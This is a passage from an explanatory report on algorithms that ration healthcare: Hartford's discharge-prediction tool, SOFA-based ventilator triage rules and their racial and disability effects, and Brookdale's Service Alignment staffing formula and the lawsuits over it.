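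Na and colleagues give a slightly smaller reduction of 0.63 days in a summary on an MIT website. Siwicki reports that by January 2026 Hartford had built the tool into its Epic record software, and nearly every medical inpatient had a prediction within 24 hours of admission. Kombert reported that stays across the network were about 5% shorter than before the tool, which is a quarter of a day on a five-day stay. He credited the tool together with more consistent daily reviews, having doctors set discharge dates, and assigning doctors to particular wards.

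These figures come from people with an interest in the tool's success. The tool's developer, H2O, is a company that Hartford created with the MIT mathematician Dimitris Bertsimas, who also co-wrote the paper that introduced the price of fairness. In MIT's *Q&A*, Bertsimas says that hospitals around the world use his group's tools, including one for managing length of stay.

### What Hartford's results leave open

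Na and colleagues report accuracy separately for each hospital but give no results by race or income, and Siwicki doesn't mention race or income. One of Hartford's hospitals is Catholic and gives special attention to poor and vulnerable patients, so Hartford could usefully check whether stays fell as much there as at the others. It could also check whether patients on Medicaid benefited as much as those with private insurance.

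The published findings on readmission do not show whether the tool makes patients leave too early. Among patients discharged from January to April 2022, those with a green alert were about three percentage points less likely to return within 30 days than those without one, and about one point less likely to return within seven days. But this was before the hospitals put the models into routine use, and patients whom the model expects to leave soon are probably healthier. The comparison suggests that a green alert is a sign of a safer discharge, but it cannot show whether readmissions rose or fell after staff began acting on the alerts. If some patients went home too soon, their families would have had to provide the missing care, and the average length of stay would have improved.

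Hartford also uses its predictions differently from how Chicago planned to. Staff compare the model's forecast with the doctor's expected discharge date, and a disagreement prompts them to discuss what is keeping the patient in hospital. This can help a patient with a social problem, as long as the problem is not reflected in the model's data. Suppose a woman has recovered but has nowhere to go. A model that uses mainly her test results and vital signs may give her a green alert, and if she is still there the next day, her team has a reason to ask why.

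Na and colleagues regard the missing social information as a limitation. Case managers' notes often record problems such as a pending approval from a care facility, and the researchers were working to add these notes to the model. The model would then correctly lower its estimate of the woman's chance of leaving, and she could lose the green alert that drew attention to her. Hartford's forecast might become more accurate but less useful for finding patients who need help, as Chicago's did when postcodes were added. Some of this may happen already, because the model's inputs include the number of days a patient has spent in hospital.

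The model's forecast of where patients will go helps those who need care after discharge. Between a third and a half of Hartford's patients go home with services or move to a facility, and these discharges take case managers the most effort. If the model identifies these patients the day after admission, a case manager can start the applications while treatment continues.

### Days saved or needs met

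Hospitals are still adopting rankings similar to Chicago's. In a student project at Tampa General Hospital in summer 2026, Gibson and Izrailov (2026) built a tool that ranks each case manager's patients in a 40-bed cardiac unit by probability of discharge. They estimate it will free 625 bed-days a year and save each case manager three to four hours a day. They plan to measure its effects after launch.

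The probability of discharge is only a rough guide to where a case manager's time does the most good. A hospital could instead maximise the days saved per hour of case-manager time, or minimise unmet discharge need, defined here as the days patients spend in hospital after they are well enough to leave. Suppose Frank and Joan will both be well enough to leave tomorrow. Frank has family at home and needs a prescription and a ride. Joan lives alone, cannot manage her stairs and needs a place in a care facility.

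| | Frank | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after tomorrow without help | 0.5 days | 10 days |
| Case-manager time needed | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Days saved by helping | 0.5 | 3 |
| Days saved per hour | 0.5 | 0.375 |

A hospital that maximises days saved per hour will help Frank first. If there are always more patients like him, a case manager can help eight of them in an eight-hour day and save four bed-days, but nobody will ever get to Joan. A hospital that gives priority to the greatest unmet need will spend the day on Joan and save three bed-days, one fewer. By Hartford's figures, the lost bed-day is worth about $1,700 in direct costs if the bed would have stayed empty, or about $2,200 in extra income if another patient would have filled it. The next patient, who might also be poor or frail, would wait longer for a bed.

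The order depends on how many days the help saves. If eight hours of work brought Joan's discharge forward by five days, the work would save 0.625 days per hour and she would come first under both objectives. A list ranked by probability of discharge would still put her below Frank, so the hospital would lose bed-days as well as neglect her. Like a no-show score, the list does not show which patients would benefit most from help. To find out, a hospital would have to record the hours its case managers spend on each patient and test how many days that work saves. Neither Chicago nor Hartford has published such data.

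Ranking only by need can waste staff time. If no facility will take Joan for a month, eight hours of phone calls may achieve nothing while eight patients like Frank each wait another half-day. A hospital could instead reserve some hours for patients who have the longest expected delays and whom its staff can help, then use the efficient ranking for the remaining hours. One case manager who spent a 40-hour week entirely on patients like Frank would save 20 bed-days. Reserving eight of those hours for Joan would reduce the total by 5%, to 19.

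## Scoring patients for scarce intensive-care beds

In an emergency, a hospital may have to rank patients for ventilators and intensive-care beds, and those ranked lowest may die. As COVID-19 spread in 2020, American states and hospitals wrote or revised plans for this, known as crisis standards of care. Most aimed to save as many lives or years of life as possible by giving scarce equipment to the patients most likely to survive.

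These plans are short published rules that staff can apply by hand, unlike no-show and discharge models. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, gives the decision to a separate triage team so that doctors do not have to choose between their own patients.

There are few reports of a hospital using such a rule to refuse someone treatment. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline During the Spring 2020* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) mentions one case of ventilator rationing in the city that spring. None of the 22 Midwestern hospitals in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) put a crisis plan into effect. Researchers have instead applied the rules to past patients' records, usually assuming that anyone refused a ventilator would have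 died.

### How the points add up

Nearly all the plans use SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. It scores each of six organ systems (lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain) from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients. Doctors originally used it to monitor intensive-care patients with sepsis, not to choose between patients.

Under the Massachusetts rule of April 2020, a SOFA score below 6 earned 1 point, 6 to 9 earned 2, 10 to 12 earned 3, and a score above 12 earned 4. A major chronic illness added 2 points, and one likely to cause death within a year added 4. Patients with a total of 1 or 2 would get ventilators first, then those with 3 to 5, then those with 6 to 8.

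Kidney disease can count twice in a patient's triage score. The kidney part of SOFA relies largely on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so a patient on long-term dialysis may score 4 for her kidneys even before she gets an infection. Suppose Ann and Ruth, both 60, have equally severe pneumonia. Ann has healthy kidneys and a SOFA score of 5. Ruth is on dialysis, so she gets 4 more points and scores 9. Some plans then add points for the kidney disease itself.

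The table shows their totals under four plans, with a lower total meaning higher priority. The first three plans use the rules that *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares. The fourth comes from *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, by Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021) at the University of Miami.

| Plan | Ann, 60 | Ruth, 60 | Ruth, if she were 76 |
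|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland (2019) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| University of Pittsburgh | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| University of California | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| University of Miami | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Ruth loses priority under every plan, but how much she loses varies widely. The choice of plan also affects real patients' priority. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* reports that one guideline put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest priority group and another put 8.9% there, and that the two groups were made up of substantially different people.

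A rule like this can lower Black patients' priority without using race. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) found a history of kidney disease in 20.4% of intensive-care admissions among Black patients and 11.9% among White patients.

### When the same score means a different risk

The score that gives Ruth lower priority may be accurate, because people with kidney failure may be less likely to survive. A miscalibrated score, by contrast, underestimates one group's chances of survival relative to other patients'.

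Miller and colleagues looked for miscalibration in 111,885 admissions to 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had the same median SOFA score, and similar shares of each group (66.9% and 68.0%) fell into Pittsburgh's top priority band. But within that band, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients, a difference that an audit comparing only the shares would have missed.

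Creatinine may partly explain the difference, because it tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients whose kidneys work equally well. Black patients in the data were also almost eight years younger on average. Adjusting for age, chronic illness and diagnosis did not remove the difference, and neither did excluding patients on dialysis.

Miller and colleagues estimated the harm by raising the SOFA limits for Black patients until the death rate among those who qualified matched that of White patients, which took two points. They conclude that in a severe shortage, Pittsburgh's bands would have wrongly kept Black patients out of the top group in 2,601 admissions, or 15.6%.

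That figure is probably too high. Equal average death rates do not imply equal risks at the cut-off, where patients are chosen. Among patients with SOFA scores of 6 to 8, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of White patients died, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. In this range, the death rate rose by roughly four percentage points with each extra SOFA point. A two-point allowance would therefore put some Black patients ahead of White patients who were more likely to survive.

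The evidence from COVID-19 patients is less consistent. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found no significant difference in deaths between Black and White patients after adjusting for SOFA score, age, chronic illness and other factors. Hermsen and colleagues built a sample from St. Louis hospitals in which 90% of patients were COVID-positive. In that sample, SOFA predicted that 13.6% of Black patients' episodes on life support would end in death, and 12.0% did. Adding age to the score lowered the prediction only to 13.4%.

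### Who would have missed out

*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence of a racial gap in priority. In April and May 2020, nurses at six Boston-area hospitals scored intensive-care patients in case ventilators ran out, though they never did. Among the 498 patients with complete scores, the Massachusetts rule put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients.

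The score predicted deaths about equally well for Black and White patients, so miscalibration probably did not cause the gap. Black patients were more severely ill on admission, and 72% of them had COVID-19, compared with 32% of White patients. But only 12 Black patients were in the lowest group, and with 11 the gap would not have been statistically significant.

The consequences would have depended on the size of the shortage. Riviello and colleagues estimate that if only the highest priority group had received ventilators, 18 of the 41 Black patients who needed one (44%) would have died instead of surviving, compared with 58 of the 203 other patients (29%). If only the lowest priority group had gone without, they estimate 2 such deaths among Black patients and 6 among other patients.

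Gershengorn and colleagues found no significant difference in priority by race or ethnicity among 1,127 patients at two Miami hospitals. They did not compare survival between groups with the same priority, so they could not have detected miscalibration. After adjustment for age and other factors, uninsured patients had scores about a third lower than those on Medicare or Medicaid, which would have given the uninsured higher priority. They may have been healthier, but the rule counted only recorded illnesses, and people who rarely see a doctor have fewer of their illnesses recorded.

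Walsh and colleagues' 2023 study simulated New York State's rule on 674 patients who were on ventilators at the height of New York City's first Covid-19 wave. Over 15 days, about 164 would have lost or been refused a ventilator. Black patients made up 11.6% of this group and 12.2% of all patients, so the rule did not affect them disproportionately, although race was missing for a third of the records.

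A more basic fault of the rule was that the people who lost out were more likely to survive with a ventilator (about 44%) than the people who received a reallocated one (about 35%). Most of them lost out when staff reassessed patients already on ventilators and found too little improvement. When Walsh and colleagues then divided the lowest priority group by current SOFA score, the number of likely survivors who lost out fell from about 73 to 47, even though 24 more people went without a ventilator in total.

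In Rochester, New York, the usual racial pattern was reversed. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, used records of 3,707 admissions and assumed one ventilator for every two patients. The table compares several rules with a lottery.

| Rule | Extra lives saved per 1,000 patients | Black patients who get a ventilator | White patients who get a ventilator |
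|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Maryland (2021) | 8.5 | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| New York (2015) | 13.1 | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| SOFA score alone | 16.6 | 51.8% | 49.7% |
| Colorado (2020), which counts age | 26.3 | 56.5% | 47.8% |
| Youngest first | 29.1 | 59.8% | 46.6% |

Black patients in Rochester were eight years younger than White patients on average and had slightly lower SOFA scores. Herington and colleagues suspect that some Black patients in poorer health went to the region's other large hospital system, which would make the results unusual. They also note that an earlier simulation with only COVID-19 patients found the opposite racial pattern. A state therefore cannot assume that a rule will affect groups the same way at all its hospitals.

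The table also shows how much age affects mortality. Hermsen and colleagues found that SOFA alone predicted similar mortality for patients under 40 (13%) and over 80 (14%), but 5% of the younger group and 31% of the older group died. Taking age into account could save more lives and help Black patients, who tend to become critically ill younger, but old people would be less likely to get a bed.

### Removing points for chronic illness

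Massachusetts changed its rule within two weeks, after advocates objected that points for chronic illness would count against minorities and disabled people. The new rule based the extra points on whether doctors thought a patient was likely to live another one or five years. Ruth could still get 2 points if her doctor doubted she would live five years.

The Boston data provide no evidence that the revision helped Black patients. Before the revision, 8.6% of Black patients and 8.2% of others received the maximum 4 points for chronic illness. Afterwards, 20.4% of Black patients and 15.2% of others received the maximum for short life expectancy. The groups were small, and neither difference was statistically significant.

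Removing the points would have more effect in some places than others. In Miller and colleagues' national data, the points lowered priority in 9.6% of Black patients' admissions and 6.8% of White patients' under a Pittsburgh-style rule. In Miami, they lowered priority for 16% of patients in each group. Removing them would not correct SOFA where it is miscalibrated.

The case for removal is stronger for disabled people. Under Maryland's 2019 plan, a man with an advanced neuromuscular disease and a SOFA score of 3 gets 5 points, 4 of them for the disease. A patient with no chronic illness and a SOFA score of 15 gets 4 points and goes first, although about two-thirds of patients with scores that high died in the national data. A hospital trying to save the most lives would not rank them this way. A hospital trying to save the most years of life might, but Herington and colleagues found that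 rules that saved more lives generally saved more years too.

Walsh and colleagues (2026) report that disability advocates have objected to counting existing conditions in these plans. Such criteria are especially open to challenge when they do not reflect a patient's own chance of leaving hospital alive. Several states revised their plans after federal civil-rights guidance in 2022. However, a plan without chronic-illness points can still penalise a disability, because SOFA's brain component grades speech and movement. A patient who could not speak before she fell ill may get extra points for it.

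### Adjusting for neighbourhood deprivation

The University of Pittsburgh's approach can also subtract a point for patients from deprived neighbourhoods, which would take Ruth from 3 to 2. When two patients are in the same SOFA band, this adjustment decides who goes first without lowering expected survival. But it gives a patient from a deprived neighbourhood with a SOFA score of 6 to 8 the same priority as a patient from a better-off area who scores below 6. In the national data, 12.4% of White patients in the higher band died, compared with 3.8% in the lower one. At those rates, about nine fewer people would survive for every hundred ventilators that went to patients in the higher band instead of the lower one.

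The total harm depends on how often this happens, which no published results establish. Walsh and colleagues (2026) describe using records of 2,365 New York patients to simulate the adjustment and seven other strategies, but they leave the outcomes for a separate publication.

In Boston, patients from socially vulnerable areas did not have significantly worse priority scores than others, so the adjustment had no clear gap to correct. However, 60% of them needed a ventilator, compared with 45% of other patients. The adjustment would have compensated these areas for having more severe illness. Tolchin (2020) discusses this reasoning as prioritarian, meaning it gives extra weight to people who are already worse off. A critic could reply that a patient with the same prognosis should not lose her place because of her address, particularly if she is poor and lives in a richer area.

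### Lotteries and reserved beds

A lottery gives everyone who needs a ventilator the same chance, whatever their health or neighbourhood, but in the Boston simulation it led to more deaths than the severity score. When 140 of 244 patients went without ventilators, there were 88 extra deaths with a lottery and 76 with the score, a difference that could be due to chance. When 30 patients went without, there were 23 with a lottery and 8 with the score. Neither method was consistently better for any racial group. Riviello and colleagues suggest keeping severity scores in some form, perhaps with a correction for racism.

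The loss of life from using a lottery was smaller in Rochester, where 363 of every 1,000 patients survived under a lottery, 371 under Maryland's rule and 392 if the youngest went first. There were 2% fewer survivors under the lottery than under Maryland's rule, and 7% fewer than if the youngest went first.

How many lives would be lost by replacing a score with a lottery depends on how well the score predicts survival. In Boston the combined score had an AUC of 0.79. In the St. Louis hospitals, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54, and New York's three SOFA bands had one of 0.51, barely better than guessing. A hospital that ranked patients by those bands would save few more lives than one that drew lots, and it would deny some patients an equal chance at a bed.

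Defenders of maximising survival can point out that a more equal rule may be worse for the people it is meant to protect. Herington and colleagues make this argument about New York's rule, which produced nearly equal gains for Black and White patients in Rochester. Compared with a lottery, it saved 16 lives per 1,000 Black patients, whereas Colorado's rule saved 86. For White patients, New York's rule saved about 14 lives per 1,000 and Colorado's about 8. Choosing New York's rule is therefore not quite "levelling down", as Herington and colleagues call it, because that term usually means making some people worse off without benefiting anyone. But White patients' gain is small compared with Black patients' loss.

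According to surveys that Gershengorn and colleagues cite, clinicians tend to favour counting both immediate survival and later life expectancy, while the public prefers to save the most lives regardless of how long people will live. Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to prefer first come, first served, which avoids scores but favours people who can get to a hospital quickly.

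Reserving beds is a compromise between ranking and equal shares. A hospital sets some beds aside for a group, such as patients from deprived postcodes, and ranks people by score within that group. Organ donation and school voucher programmes already use this approach. Miller and colleagues describe it but do not simulate it.

The effect of a reserve depends on the order in which staff fill the beds. Suppose a hospital has ten beds, three of them reserved for patients from deprived areas, and those patients rank 3rd, 8th, 12th and 13th by score. Without a reserve, two of them get a bed. If staff fill the reserved beds first, the patients ranked 3rd, 8th and 12th take them, and the other seven beds go to people from better-off areas. If staff fill the seven open beds first, the patient ranked 3rd gets one of those, and the other three get the reserved beds. Two hospitals that both announce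 a 30% reserve could therefore admit different people from the same group of patients.

### Rationing without a formula

Hospitals also run short of beds in ordinary times, when no crisis plan applies and staff decide who waits. *Rationing by Race* (Singh and Venkataramani, 2022) examined more than 107,000 admissions to two hospitals in the south-eastern United States between 2015 and 2018. As the hospitals filled, deaths rose among Black patients but not among White patients. At 90% to 95% occupancy, mortality had increased about 15% more for Black patients than for White patients.

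Longer waits may be one reason. At every level of occupancy, Black patients with serious underlying illness waited longer for a bed than healthier White patients. When the hospitals were fullest, waits still differed by race but no longer by medical need. Staff also rated Black patients as less urgent on average. Singh and Venkataramani think busy staff have less time to assess each patient and rely more on racially biased shortcuts.

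This interpretation holds only if Black patients did not arrive sicker, relative to White patients, at the busiest times than at other times. Singh and Venkataramani checked more than a dozen characteristics, including vital signs and chronic illness, and found no such change. Black patients received less intensive care on average, but the study did not find that this gap widened as the hospitals filled, so the results do not show how doctors would ration ventilators.

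*Hospital Strain During the COVID-19 Pandemic and Outcomes*, a study of 5.9 million patients with sepsis, also found that deaths and serious complications rose more among minority patients than among White patients in weeks when hospitals had many COVID-19 cases. The difference was smaller when the researchers left out the first five months of the pandemic. Some of the difference may also reflect which hospitals patients went to.

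A hospital that drops its scoring rule because of a racial gap will still have to ration beds when they run out. If hurried staff make the choice instead, the gap could be larger and would be harder to detect. Researchers could test the published rules on a few hundred or a few thousand old records before anyone lost a ventilator, whereas Singh and Venkataramani needed years of time-stamped data on patients who had already waited.

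## Staffing formulas in assisted-living homes

American assisted-living homes take people who need help with daily activities such as washing, dressing and taking medicine, and many of their residents have dementia. A home that is short of carers can often hire more, so the amount of care its residents share depends largely on what the operator will pay for. No federal law regulates these homes and only 13 states require a minimum number of staff, according to The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024). Some large operators have used formulas to work out how many carers each home needs. The best-documented formula is Service Alignment, which belongs to Brookdale Senior Living, the country's largest operator, with 652 homes in 2024.

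### From stopwatch to staffing level

Service Alignment began in the early 2000s at Alterra Healthcare, which later became part of Brookdale. Executives used stopwatches to time carers as they made beds, changed soiled briefs and did other routine tasks. Between 2013 and 2016, Brookdale grew to almost 1,200 homes and extended the system to all of them.

The calculation is simple. Staff assess each resident and list the tasks that he or she needs help with. Each task has a standard time from the stopwatch studies. The software adds up the times for every resident on a shift, and the total determines how many carers the manager should schedule:

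carers needed = total task minutes on the shift ÷ minutes that one carer works

Suppose 30 residents need an average of 32 minutes of help each during an eight-hour day shift. The total is 960 minutes, and one carer works 480, so the home needs two carers.

A formula like this can improve on habit or guesswork. If a home's residents become frailer, the total rises and the manager can use it to ask for more staff. But Brookdale also wanted to control its costs. In 2013 its chief executive, Andrew Smith, told financial analysts that one of the main goals was "to make sure that we don't over-staff". If a company treats the formula's result as the most that a manager may schedule, it is in effect minimising its wage bill, subject only to carers having enough time for the listed tasks. Carers then have to take time from some residents' care to do work that is not on the list or that takes longer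 than its standard time.

### Why average times fall short in dementia care

Ten former directors of Brookdale homes told The Washington Post that the system did not account for the work of caring for people with dementia. A shower can take two or three times as long as usual because residents often refuse to undress in front of a carer they do not remember, and the carer has to persuade them patiently. At a home near Fort Worth, carers had a standard 20 minutes to undress, shower and dress a resident, and they constantly fell behind.

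A staffing formula based on a company's average task times can allow too little time in units where residents need more help. Suppose a shower takes 16 minutes for the 80% of residents without dementia and 36 minutes for the 20% who have it, so the formula allows the average of 20 minutes. In a locked dementia unit, every shower then takes 16 minutes longer than the formula allows. If eight residents shower on one shift, the carers need 128 extra minutes, more than a quarter of one person's working day.

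A separate allowance for dementia would correct this error if it were large enough. Brookdale had one. At one home in 2024, residents with special cognitive or psychological needs paid an extra $468 to $703 a month, and the Post calculated from the home's daily plan that they got an average of about 14 minutes of additional care a day. That is about seven hours a month, at roughly $67 to $100 an hour. In the example above, a single shower would take more than the whole day's allowance.

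Even if the average workload for each unit is accurate, a home that schedules exactly enough carers to meet it will be short-staffed on about half of its shifts, because the work varies from day to day. Carers' spare time on a quiet day does not help residents who need more time on another day.

Residents also need more care at certain hours. If ten residents each need 25 minutes of help to get up between seven and nine, that is 250 minutes of work in 120 minutes, so the home needs three carers. The whole shift might involve only 900 minutes of work, which two carers could cover.

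The calculation handles supervision worst, because supervision depends on somebody being nearby. If a lone night carer has four hours of timed tasks in an eight-hour shift, a resident who gets out of bed at a random moment has an even chance of doing so while the carer is with someone else, even though the carer appears to have plenty of spare time. At a home in New Port Richey, Florida, the software recommended fewer carers than there were buildings. The director of a four-building home in Denver resigned after three months over the same problem.

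Former managers said that when tasks took longer than the time allotted, some residents went without showers, rooms stayed dirty and people who needed close supervision did not get it. Residents with dementia are probably the most at risk of missing care. Their care takes the most time, and residents who cannot remember whether they had a shower are unlikely to complain about missing one.

### How Brookdale used the numbers

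The Post's reporters interviewed more than 35 current and former Brookdale employees and read court records and internal company documents. Their strongest evidence is an email in which Kelly Rubin, a senior director in charge of the staffing software, told regional managers that no home would get more than two additional full-time employees, even if the software showed that it needed more. Many other homes had to cut staff when Brookdale introduced the software, according to the documents and interviews.

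If a company makes all the cuts a formula recommends but only some of the hires, staffing falls even if the formula is right on average. Suppose the software shows that one home has four carers too many and another has four too few. Moving four jobs would leave the total unchanged. But if the company adds at most two carers to a home, the first home loses four and the second gains two, so residents of the two homes together have two fewer carers than the company calculated they need.

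Rubin told the Post that she had expected increases because Brookdale staffed its homes more generously than the roughly 500 newly acquired ones that were changing systems. She said she meant her message to help local managers evaluate the new guidance and adjust it to residents' actual needs.

Brookdale rejects the Post's account. In a statement to Senior Housing News, it called Service Alignment "a resource to help guide community leaders" and said that the tool does not set maximum staffing levels and that local leaders could adjust staffing to meet residents' needs. The company also told the Post that the tool accounts for each building's layout and feedback from local managers. Argentum, a trade association, accused the newspaper of relying on isolated events. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reported that Argentum cited national surveys in which 90% of residents of senior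 living homes were highly satisfied. Such surveys may not reflect the experience of people with advanced dementia, who are less able to answer them.

Brookdale's staffing software may not set a maximum, but at least some managers had good reason to treat its result as one. When managers of a Chicago home complained that its tiny lifts made every trip to dinner take longer than the software's estimate, the company sent someone to study the problem and then restored the earlier staffing level. But former employees said that managers who scheduled more staff than the software calculated had to submit a plan of correction, and that those who repeatedly overscheduled could lose part of their annual bonus. Brookdale called this description inaccurate without elaborating. Patricia McNeal, who ran a home in Jacksonville, Florida, added workers without approval by listing them as trainees. Documents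 show that Brookdale fired her for this, saying she had not shown "good stewardship" of its resources.

Brookdale lost money in 18 of the 19 years before the Post's investigation, so it did not get rich from what residents lost. Homes with thin finances can afford to hire fewer staff, and requiring them to hire more might lead them to raise fees that some residents can barely pay.

### Evidence of harm

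A few weeks after McNeal's dismissal, Louise Walker, an 89-year-old with dementia and a high risk of falling, died after a fall in her room at the Jacksonville home. Two employees were looking after more than a dozen residents in the dementia unit. Police found that Walker had been alone for two hours and 40 minutes, although the home's policy was to check on residents at least every two hours. State investigators cited Brookdale for neglect because of poor supervision and a slow response.

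The citation is an official finding about that night, but it does not establish that Service Alignment caused the death. A medication technician had gone home early. The carer who found Walker was on her fourth 12-hour night shift of the week and took 40 minutes to call an ambulance. Brookdale denied wrongdoing, and its lawyers pointed out that the family's own medical expert could not say that a faster response would have saved Walker.

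Most of the other evidence of harm also comes from individual cases. In 2016 a night worker at another Florida home told the company's tip line that colleagues were wiping residents down instead of showering them, and had set the thermostat to 64°F (18°C) because the cold kept people in bed. In a California lawsuit, relatives described residents with broken bones and residents covered in faeces. These accounts show what can happen in a home with too few carers, but not how much more often it happened in homes where the formula had cut staff.

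In a lawsuit by residents in Tennessee, an expert for the plaintiffs analyzed time sheets from seven Brookdale homes in North Carolina, one of the states with a legal staffing minimum. All seven fell below the minimum on at least 10% of shifts between 2016 and 2022, and four did so on at least a third. Brookdale's expert objected that the analysis missed employees, such as cooks, who clocked in under another department and then helped with care. The share of shifts below the minimum also doesn't show whether residents were injured.

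Brookdale's records might allow a better test. The company introduced the system over about three years, and it lowered staffing at some homes and raised it at others. Researchers could compare falls, hospital visits and deaths before and after the change in both kinds of home. If the cuts did harm, these should have risen most where staffing fell most, after allowing for how frail the residents were.

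### Simulating a care home

Lawyers for residents have used two methods to estimate how many necessary staffing hours a home failed to provide. Both appear in *Stiner v. Brookdale Order re Class Certification* (2023), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a suit over Brookdale's California homes.

Cristina Flores, a nurse with a doctorate in health policy, did what she called a "simple math analysis". For each day, she added up the time needed for all the services residents were due and compared it with the hours staff had worked. She concluded that all six homes she studied were chronically understaffed. Brookdale objected that her sums left out ways of saving time, such as combining tasks or helping several residents at once. One carer can supervise several people at lunch, for example. But such sums can also understate the staff needed, because they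 leave out the morning rush and the time spent walking between rooms.

Dale Schroyer, a systems engineer, used discrete-event simulation, in which a computer works through a day from one event to the next. A resident needs help, a free carer walks to the room, and the task takes an amount of time that can vary at random. If every carer is busy, the resident waits. After running the same day many times, the analyst can see how many hours of work the staff could not finish. Hospitals have used Schroyer's software, MedModel, to plan their staffing.

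Schroyer used the floor plans and records of the same six homes to run more than 1.3 million tests on days within a three-year period, and found an average daily shortfall of 41.5%. If this is a share of the hours required, as the plaintiffs' damages expert appears to have assumed, the homes had fewer than 59 hours of staff time for every 100 they needed.

This is a very large gap, and the number of tests is no reason to trust it. Running the simulation 1.3 million times reduces random error but doesn't correct any task times that were too long. Brookdale accepted that the method can be reliable but said that Schroyer had used unverified assumptions and skipped at least two essential checks. It also objected that the plaintiffs' experts counted only the hours of certain staff. The judge ruled that these objections affected the weight of the evidence, not whether it could be admitted, and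 he did not find that the homes were 41.5% short.

Schroyer and Flores also worked on a similar case against Sunrise Senior Living, a rival operator. Part of Flores's evidence on task times in that case came from a study in her own six-resident homes, which are far smaller than Sunrise's. She acknowledged the limited sample and said she had also relied on more than 25 years of nursing experience and on Sunrise's own estimates. An independent team could settle many of these disputes by timing a random sample of tasks in the homes at issue.

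### Two class actions with different results

The California residents sued Brookdale in July 2017. Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld's *Fourth Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2023) alleges that the company "systemically understaffs its facilities" to raise its profits. The plaintiffs wanted to sue on behalf of thousands of residents, which requires a judge to certify a class of people whose claims have enough in common.

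In March 2023 the judge refused to certify the understaffing class. He reasoned that a court could decide whether a resident needed more staff only by examining how her home was staffed, what its carers did or failed to do, and how this affected her. The plaintiffs had not shown that the homes were similarly staffed. Flores's results varied widely between homes, and Brookdale had produced evidence that local directors had discretion over staffing. The judge also rejected a class of residents who said Brookdale had misled them into overpaying, because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that every resident had paid too much. He certified a smaller class of wheelchair and scooter users who objected to a transport policy.

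The refusal was not a finding that Brookdale had enough staff, but it is relevant to the formula's role. If homes using the same software had very different shortfalls, then local managers, recruitment problems or residents' needs must explain part of the difference.

In *Heredia v. Sunrise Senior Living, LLC* (2021), by contrast, a judge in the US District Court for the Central District of California certified a class of residents from 43 California homes. The residents had signed similar agreements describing how the company would assess their needs, and all were subject to the same staffing model. The main legal question was whether Sunrise's statements would probably mislead a reasonable consumer, which a court can answer once for the whole class. The plaintiffs also had evidence, which Sunrise disputed, that local staff had little freedom to vary carers' hours. The judge did not rely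 heavily on Schroyer's shortfall figures. The Ninth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision in August and accepted the expert declarations as sufficient common proof of understaffing at that stage.

Local discretion over staffing mattered in both the Sunrise and Brookdale cases. It is an operator's best answer to the charge that a formula sets its staffing, and it also makes it harder for residents to sue as a group. Gordon and Vu (2023), in *Class Action Staffing Claims Against Senior Living Communities*, a briefing by industry lawyers, argue that the Sunrise decision "effectively overruled" the refusal to certify a class in the Brookdale case. However, no class was certified for the Brookdale residents' understaffing claims before their case settled.

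### What the settlements changed

The Sunrise case ended in an $18.2 million settlement with more than 4,100 class members, as reported in Mealey's *Judge Orders Class Notified In $18.2M Settlement Of Senior Home Understaffing Suit* (2024). After $10.5 million in lawyers' fees, the remaining $7.7 million comes to at most about $1,900 per class member, less than half the $4,650 that Louise Walker paid Brookdale each month.

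The Brookdale residents' settlement, which the judge approved on 24 October 2025, is mainly about disability access. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld, Brookdale will renovate three homes and let residents stay in their wheelchairs when they ride in its vehicles. The staffing terms apply at only two homes, San Ramon and Scotts Valley, and come from a separate agreement with individual plaintiffs. *Declaration of Gay Crosthwait Grunfeld in Support of Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion* (Grunfeld, 2025) describes these terms, which require Brookdale to be more open about how it sets staffing, make a "reasonable determination" of the hours that residents' care requires, and report on staffing to the plaintiffs' lawyers for two years.

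The promise contains no number, and it lets Brookdale consider carers' ability to do several tasks at once and the local director's discretion. Its value will depend on what the lawyers do with the reports. The case took eight years, and four of the eight residents whose care it concerned had died by the time it ended. Grunfeld also says her team struggled throughout to find current residents willing to testify.

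Patricia Templin, a Brookdale shareholder, also sued. She alleged in 2021 that directors and executives had breached their duties to the company, and harmed it, by relying on a staffing algorithm that led to chronic understaffing. Brookdale denied this. A federal judge in Tennessee approved a settlement in July 2025 under which the company will adopt corporate governance reforms and pay $1.9 million in legal fees and expenses. *Brookdale to implement reforms, pay $1.9 million in attorney's fees* (Bonvissuto, 2025) reports that court documents did not specify the reforms, so it is unclear whether residents will get any more care.

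Other operators have settled suits over how they set staffing. According to McKnight's, Emeritus paid $13.5 million and Atria paid $6.4 million in 2016, Aegis paid $16.25 million in 2021, and Oakmont paid $9 million in 2024. The suits against Aegis alleged that it staffed its homes according to fixed budgets rather than residents' needs. A pending suit accuses Chancellor Senior Management of calculating each resident's hours of care to set the bill but not staffing.

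### A minimum based on assessed minutes

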